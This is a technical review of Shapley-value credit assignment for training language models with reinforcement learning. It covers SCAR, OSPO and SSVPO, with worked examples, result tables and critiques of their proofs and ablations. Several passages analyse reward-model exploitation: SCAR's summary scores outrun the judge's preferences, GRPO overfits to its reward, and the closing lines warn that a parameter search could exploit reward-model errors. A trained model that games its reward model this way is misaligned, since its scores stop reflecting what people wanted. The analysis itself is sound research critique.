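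In the dress query, the three phrases have Shapley credits of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.04. With α = 0.8, they receive rewards of 0.432, 0.192 and 0.032, and the last token also receives 0.164, a fifth of the full score of 0.82. The rewards still add up to 0.82.

Giving rewards earlier can speed up learning because PPO usually gives distant rewards less direct weight and relies on the critic for the rest. With a weight of 0.95 per token, the setting Nath and colleagues use for their PPO baseline, a reward 50 tokens away directly contributes only 8% of its value. If the critic predicts badly early in training, the training signal for the first tokens is poor. Learning from a reward at the end of the current phrase depends much less on the critic.

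### What the invariance proof covers

Cao and colleagues prove that the SCAR reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where a policy is the model's rule for choosing tokens. Shapley and Owen credits add up to the full score, so every response earns the same total reward under SCAR as in ordinary training. Each policy's expected total reward is therefore also the same, so the same policy is optimal.

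The proof sets the score of an empty text to zero. If the software measures that score instead, the credits add up to the full score minus the empty score. This subtracts the same amount from every response to a prompt, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The amount could vary with response length if the reward model scores a long row of blanks differently from a short one, but every response in the summarisation experiment has 53 tokens.

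However, PPO credits each token only with the rewards that come after it, rather than with the total. This is safe when later choices can't affect earlier rewards. Under SCAR they can, because the Shapley value of an early span depends on the spans that the model writes after it.

Suppose the model has written "blue midi dress", which scores 0.60, and now chooses a second and final phrase. Adding "summer wedding" raises the score to 0.85, and the Shapley value gives the new phrase 0.275. Adding "mid-length dress in blue" leaves the score at 0.60, but the two phrases are interchangeable, so they split it equally and the repetition gets 0.30. With α = 1, the repetition earns more future reward than the useful phrase. "Blue midi dress" gets only 0.30 with the repetition, compared with 0.575 with "summer wedding", but PPO doesn't count that loss when it evaluates the second phrase.

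With α = 0.8, the useful phrase receives more than the repetition (0.39 versus 0.36) because a fifth of the full score arrives at the end. Weaker phrases can still receive less than the repetition. For example, a phrase that adds 0.10 in every context would receive 0.22. The theorem about the best policy still holds, but PPO's updates are not guaranteed to reach that policy.

RED's credits avoid the problem because they are marginal contributions in reading order, so later text can't change them. "Summer wedding" would get 0.25 and the repetition would get nothing. Cao and colleagues don't measure repetition in SCAR's outputs, so we don't know how much the incentive matters in practice. They set α to 1.0 for summaries and 0.8 for the other two tasks, and don't test other values.

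### SCAR's three experiments

Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to complete film reviews positively, Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, and OpenLLaMA-7B to answer users' requests helpfully. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, a one-billion-parameter reward model scored the summaries, and a three-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. To suit the lengths of the outputs, the spans were tokens for reviews, constituents for summaries and sentences for answers. On each task, all methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used PPO. The table gives average rewards on test prompts over five random seeds.

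| Task | Ordinary training | Equal credit for every token | SCAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR also scored higher than attention-based credit on all three tasks. The equal-credit column shows what early rewards achieve without any information about the spans. On helpful answers, equal credit did worse than ordinary training, so SCAR's gain there can't come merely from spreading the reward out.

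Several of the reported spreads over five seeds are 0.00 or 0.01, including all three for helpful answers in the table. These are surprisingly small for separate training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. They may come from repeated evaluations instead, in which case they are weak evidence of how reliably training reaches these scores.

SCAR's advantage was more modest when judge models compared the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons, and to those from attention-based credit in 60.3%. On the task of giving helpful answers, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR to ordinary training in 56.3% of comparisons and to attention-based credit in 54.9%. Each percentage is based on about 1,000 responses, so even the smallest is about three standard errors above 50%.

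The summary scores suggest that SCAR partly exploited the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary that scores 4.35 should beat one that scores 1.60 in 94% of human comparisons, far more often than Gemini preferred it. For helpful answers, the same calculation predicts 59%, close to the judge's 56.3%. Averages give only a rough prediction, and Gemini may miss real differences between summaries. But the summarisation reward model matched human preferences on only about 74% of pairs, so it makes many errors that training could exploit.

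On film reviews, Cao and colleagues also measured reward against distance from the starting model. SCAR achieved a higher reward than ordinary training at a given distance, so its higher score on this task did not simply come from letting the model change more.

### From a group score to token updates in OSPO

GRPO has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their scores. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* explains, PPO computes an advantage for each token, while GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage:

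Â = (R − μ) / σ

R is the response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If the dress query scores 0.82 in a group with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.10, its advantage is +1. In a group with a mean of 0.92 and the same standard deviation, its advantage is −1.

Nath and colleagues rescale this advantage by the span credits. For a response of T tokens, token t gets

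A_t = T × (φ_t / Σφ) × Â

where φ_t is the token's credit and Σφ is the sum over all tokens. Multiplying by T keeps the average of the A_t equal to Â. Without it, the average would shrink as responses got longer.

For simplicity, suppose each phrase of the dress query is one token. The contiguous averages are 0.54, 0.267 and 0.04. With an advantage of +1, "blue midi dress" gets +1.91, "summer wedding" gets +0.94 and "elegant style" gets +0.14. This is sensible because training most strongly reinforces the phrases that contributed most to the score.

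### Responses that score below average

With an advantage of −1, the same rule gives −1.91, −0.94 and −0.14. Training discourages "blue midi dress" most, although it added more to the score than the other two phrases combined, and barely discourages "elegant style". This happens because the rule uses each phrase's contribution to the score as its share of the blame for scoring below the rest of the group.

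Negative credits cause the opposite error. If the three credits were 0.60, 0.25 and −0.03, an advantage of −1 would give "elegant style" an update of +0.11. The rule would make the model more likely to write the phrase because the phrase lowered the score of a poor response.

These errors don't necessarily cancel across a group. Suppose one response combines "blue midi dress" with "summer wedding" and scores 0.85, and the other combines "blue midi dress" with "for her", a filler that scores 0 alone and adds nothing. Their advantages are +1 and −1. The updates for each phrase add up to the following totals.

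| Phrase | GRPO | OSPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blue midi dress (in both responses) | 0 | −0.65 |
| Summer wedding | +1.00 | +0.65 |
| For her | −1.00 | 0 |

GRPO discourages the filler and neither encourages nor discourages the shared phrase. OSPO discourages the shared phrase, because that phrase has a larger share of the credit in the weak response than in the strong one, and has no effect on the filler. In this example, attributing the score to the phrase that produced it makes the update worse.

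PPO with SCAR's rewards doesn't have this problem because it subtracts a prediction from the rewards instead of multiplying the two. A group method could do something similar by starting every span at Â and adding a multiple of the difference between its credit and the average credit. With a multiple of 3, the phrases of the below-average dress query get −0.23, −1.05 and −1.73. The average is still −1, but training now discourages "elegant style" most. This suggestion is untested, and the right multiple would depend on the scale of the scores.

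OSPO's rule also divides by the sum of the credits, which can be close to zero. Credits of 0.30, −0.28 and 0.01 add up to 0.03, so with an advantage of +1 the updates are +30, −28 and +1. Their average equals the advantage, as it should, but the individual values are useless. If every partial query scores zero, the formula becomes 0/0. The published algorithm has no step for either case. It also treats above-average and below-average responses alike.

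### Why equal averages don't preserve the best policy

Nath and colleagues claim that OSPO preserves the optimal policy through potential-based reward shaping. That technique adds rewards that sum to the same fixed amount over any complete text, so they change every policy's total reward equally. OSPO instead multiplies advantages, and Lemma A.1 proves only that this leaves the average advantage over a response's tokens unchanged.

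Each token's advantage changes the probability of that token in its own context, so the average isn't enough. Moving an advantage of 1 from "for her" to "blue midi dress" leaves the average unchanged but teaches the model something different.

The policy can end up worse. Suppose, for example, that a model always writes "blue midi dress", which scores 0.60 alone, and then chooses between "for her" and "vintage" with equal probability. Each of these scores 0 alone. Adding "for her" leaves the query at 0.60, and adding "vintage" lowers it to 0.54, so their credits are 0 and −0.03. The response with "for her" has an advantage of +1, and the one with "vintage" has an advantage of −1. OSPO gives "for her" an update of zero and "vintage" an update of +0.11.

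Training therefore makes "vintage" more likely. As long as the model sometimes writes each query, the "vintage" query remains below average and its credit remains negative, so the error repeats. The model moves towards always choosing the worse query, whereas GRPO would move it towards the better one. Even exact credits don't prevent this, because with only two spans the contiguous average already equals the Shapley value.

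### The rank and clip variants

Nath and colleagues test two variants that limit how much one span can dominate. One of them, OSPO-RANK, replaces the credits with their ranks, starting from 0 for the lowest. In a response made up of three one-token phrases, the phrases get 2, 1 and 0 times the advantage, whether their credits are nearly equal or far apart. Even in a long response, no token gets more than twice the advantage.

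Using ranks removes the negative multipliers and avoids dividing by a sum near zero. But in a below-average response, the most useful phrase still gets the largest penalty, and the least useful one gets none, even if it is harmful.

OSPO-CLIP keeps the proportional rule but limits each token's advantage to two standard deviations of the group's advantages on either side of zero. This prevents an update of +30 but doesn't correct a wrong sign. It also changes the average token advantage, which Nath and colleagues say it preserves. If one of eight tokens has 80% of the credit and the response's advantage is +1, the proportional rule gives that token 6.4 and the other seven share 1.6. Clipping 6.4 to 2 lowers the average from 1 to 0.45.

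In practice, the proportional version did best. This could mean that large differences between spans are useful, or that the sign problem rarely does enough harm to outweigh the gains from above-average responses. Nath and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by applying span credit only to responses with a positive advantage and treating all spans in the rest equally, as GRPO does.

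### OSPO against GRPO and PPO

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 2,000 steps with eight responses per prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good examples, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse ones. The table gives NDCG on the test queries.

| Method | ESCI (Amazon queries) | H&M (fashion queries) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.398 | 0.373 |
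| DPO | 0.431 | 0.396 |
| GRPO | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| OSPO-RANK | 0.485 | 0.399 |
| OSPO-CLIP | 0.495 | 0.403 |
| OSPO, proportional | 0.522 | 0.436 |

Proportional OSPO improved on GRPO by 25% for Amazon queries and 15% for fashion queries. But GRPO is a weak baseline here. On Amazon queries, it scored below the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, which reached 0.439. Nath and colleagues don't report a score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show how much training with either method improved it.

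Overfitting may partly explain GRPO's low score. GRPO earned more reward than OSPO during training (0.760 against 0.698), but its test score collapsed somewhere between steps 400 and 750, which Nath and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the reward. These runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, a standard protection against overfitting. If the table's score comes from GRPO's final model rather than its best one, part of the gap may reflect when training stopped.

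Another possible cause is how OSPO treats reasoning. The models reason before they answer, but OSPO calculates credit only for the answer. If the reasoning tokens have zero credit, the formula gives them zero advantage, while GRPO updates all of them. In a response with 150 reasoning tokens and 50 answer tokens, the average advantage per answer token would then be four times as large as under GRPO. This could explain why OSPO's reasoning stayed long while GRPO's became shorter, whether or not the phrase credits were good.

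A useful control would shuffle the credits among the answer's phrases while keeping the total update the same. If shuffled credits worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would come from concentrating the update on some phrases, not from identifying which phrases helped.

Nath and colleagues also compared OSPO with PPO on fashion queries, using smaller models that had all received the same supervised fine-tuning. With three billion parameters, the starting model scored 0.390, compared with 0.422 after training with OSPO, 0.403 with PPO and 0.385 with GRPO. With 1.5 billion, the scores were 0.361 for OSPO, 0.333 for PPO and 0.307 for GRPO. OSPO's lead over PPO is more interesting than its lead over GRPO because PPO's critic is designed to solve the credit problem.

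The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The standard errors, at most 0.008 for OSPO and PPO, come from three evaluations rather than three training runs. PPO's learning rate was also one fifth of OSPO's, although PPO made four passes over each batch of responses. Tuning PPO might narrow or close the gap.

The same untrained models have different fashion scores in the results for the large models and the results for the small models. The untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 0.348 in the first set and 0.304 in the second, while the one with three billion scores 0.332 and 0.384. Neither model changed, so the evaluations must have differed in their queries, settings or sampled responses. These differences of 0.044 and 0.052 are nearly as large as OSPO's lead of 0.057 over GRPO with seven billion parameters. Comparisons within one set of results are fairer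 than comparisons between sets, but the shifts show that a difference of 0.05 can have causes other than the training method.

### Results outside product search

For texts about shoppers' tastes, a judge model preferred OSPO's output to GRPO's in 49.1% of comparisons and GRPO's in 42.5%. The other 38 were ties, which implies about 450 comparisons in total. Counting each tie as half a win gives OSPO 53.3%, which is 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Against supervised fine-tuning, OSPO's share is 62%, which is hard to explain by chance.

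Nath and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively, almost the same task as SCAR's first experiment. Over three seeds, OSPO learned faster than GRPO and two of its variants and reached a higher reward. However, GRPO's completions shrank to almost nothing by step 300. Cao and colleagues required completions of 16 to 24 tokens, which rules out this failure. A minimum length would have made the OSPO experiment a better test of credit.

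This task would also have allowed a direct comparison with SCAR. The objection about scoring fragments doesn't apply here, because Nath and colleagues use a classifier to score fragments of reviews. Their other reason for leaving SCAR out was that it had no public training code.

### A changed search engine

A model that learns to write good queries should still do well if the shop changes its search engine. Nath and colleagues tested this by swapping the text encoders of their two search systems after training. They conclude that a model trained with OSPO learns to write queries that don't depend on a particular engine, but the main text and the appendix give different results for this test.

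| NDCG after the change | GRPO | OSPO-RANK | OSPO, proportional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon queries, main text | 0.301 | 0.368 | 0.394 |
| Amazon queries, appendix | 0.226 | 0.268 | 0.369 |
| Fashion queries, main text | 0.184 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Fashion queries, appendix | 0.184 | 0.202 | 0.190 |

Proportional OSPO beats GRPO in every row, but it also started from a higher score, so the share of the original score that survives the change is a better measure of robustness. On Amazon queries, the figures in the main text imply that OSPO kept 75% and GRPO 72%, while those in the appendix imply 71% and 54%. OSPO is therefore either slightly or much more robust on Amazon queries, depending on which figures are correct.

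On fashion queries, both sets agree for these two methods, and they don't support the claim. OSPO kept 44% of its score and GRPO kept 49%. Both ended below the 0.216 that the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored with the new encoder. OSPO seems to have learned a good deal about the particular search engine used to train it.

### The contiguity ablation

OSPO differs from earlier methods mainly in allowing only contiguous coalitions. To test this restriction, Nath and colleagues trained some models with coalitions that could contain gaps. On Amazon queries, the best contiguous run averaged an NDCG of 0.782 during training, while the corresponding run with gaps averaged 0.113. They conclude that gaps scatter credit over unrelated segments.

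The runs also differed in how many coalitions they could score. The contiguous run could score up to 96 per response, but the runs with gaps could score only 8 or 16, although they had far more to choose from. Two random coalitions rarely differ by exactly one span, so few of the scores could be compared.

For a query of eight phrases, scoring every contiguous coalition gives 64 comparisons, eight for each phrase. If the software instead scores the empty query, the full query and 14 random subsets, it gets fewer than four usable comparisons on average, so at least half of the phrases have none. With a budget of 8, it gets less than one comparison on average for the entire query. The resulting credits would be close to arbitrary even if the search engine handled gaps perfectly.

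Better sampling would have avoided this. Sixteen scorings are enough to add the phrases one at a time in two complete orders, which gives two comparisons for every phrase. A fair test would either use that method or score all 256 subsets of a short query before comparing the two rules.

The number of responses per prompt may have differed too. Nath and colleagues report that contiguous runs with two responses instead of eight scored no more than 0.25, but they don't state how many responses the runs with gaps used. If those runs used two, 0.113 should be compared with 0.25, not 0.782. In either case, the experiment shows that training fails with very poor credit estimates, but it can't show that gaps made the estimates poor.

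### Noise between coalition widths

The other ablations vary the maximum width of a coalition. The Amazon runs with maximum widths of 8, 12 and 16 scored 0.782, 0.595 and 0.764. On the fashion queries, these settings evaluate almost the same coalitions. If the Amazon queries are similar in length to the fashion queries, the three runs used nearly the same credits, and the differences between their scores would be mostly noise.

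The difference of 0.169 between widths 12 and 16 is larger than OSPO's lead of 0.104 over GRPO in the main Amazon results, but the ablation scores are noisier because they come from small batches during training. Every recall figure is a multiple of 1/80, which is consistent with ten evaluations of eight queries with one relevant product each. A recall of 0.84 on 80 queries has a standard error of about 0.04, so the order of the five best settings, with NDCGs between 0.75 and 0.79, means little.

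Chance seems to have affected the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score at width 2 as well as at width 12. At width 2, a budget of 32 coalitions gave an NDCG of 0.264 and a budget of 64 gave 0.332. The smaller budget omits coalitions only when a query has at least 16 phrases, so both budgets should have produced the same credits for nearly every response. Nath and colleagues attribute many of these differences to overfitting, regularisation and coalition noise, but such explanations should wait until each setting has been repeated with several seeds.

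The run with a maximum width of 1 tests whether combinations matter. In a query of three or more phrases, each phrase's credit is its solo score, with no comparison between contexts. This setting scored 0.718 on Amazon queries, below the best run but above two wider ones. During training on fashion queries, it had the highest average reward of eight settings, although all eight were between 0.686 and 0.691. With the small model, it scored 0.222, the lowest of nine scores.

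These mixed results leave open whether OSPO needs game theory. Solo scores ignore interactions between phrases, but they require only one scoring per phrase. A well-replicated comparison of solo scores, contiguous averages and exact Shapley values would show whether the more elaborate methods improve training enough to justify their extra computation.

### Other methods that train with Shapley credit

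All of these results come from the methods' developers, and neither team ran the other's method. In a third line of work, *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the general idea to a different problem, training language models on mathematical reasoning, with each reasoning step as a player. Cao and colleagues expected this case to be difficult for SCAR.

SSVPO rearranges the steps of a solution into alternative chains and measures what each step adds when it joins a chain. Its Sequential Shapley Value combines these contributions and serves as a baseline for the advantage in PPO. The method also looks for steps with zero credit, so that training can shorten the model's reasoning.

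On seven benchmarks, Li and colleagues report better results than three methods that reward only the outcome, including GRPO, and two that assign credit within a response in other ways. One of those two, Segment Policy Optimization, values a step by sampling fresh continuations. Accuracy rose by up to 11.6% over standard methods, and token use fell by up to 18.1%. These are the best cases, so they don't indicate a typical gain. Comparison with the other credit methods is a stronger test than comparison with GRPO alone, because those methods also give early steps their own feedback.

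Removing steps with zero credit is safe only for some kinds of redundancy. Under the ordinary Shapley value, two interchangeable steps would both get some credit, so neither would be removed. A step that helps in some chains and hurts in others could get zero credit and be removed. Whether the sequential version handles these cases better depends on which chains it includes and how it weights them.

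Koo and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the method estimates a reward for each token with explanation techniques, including Shapley values, and combines the estimates through a function with adjustable parameters. An outer loop searches for good parameters by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which parameters to try next.

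SCAR avoids this search by using the credits directly with a fixed α. This saves computation but assumes the credits are equally reliable on every task. A search could give unreliable credits less weight, which would help when a reward model scores fragments badly. But it could also find settings that exploit the reward model's errors more effectively, so it should evaluate each setting using something other than the reward that training maximises.
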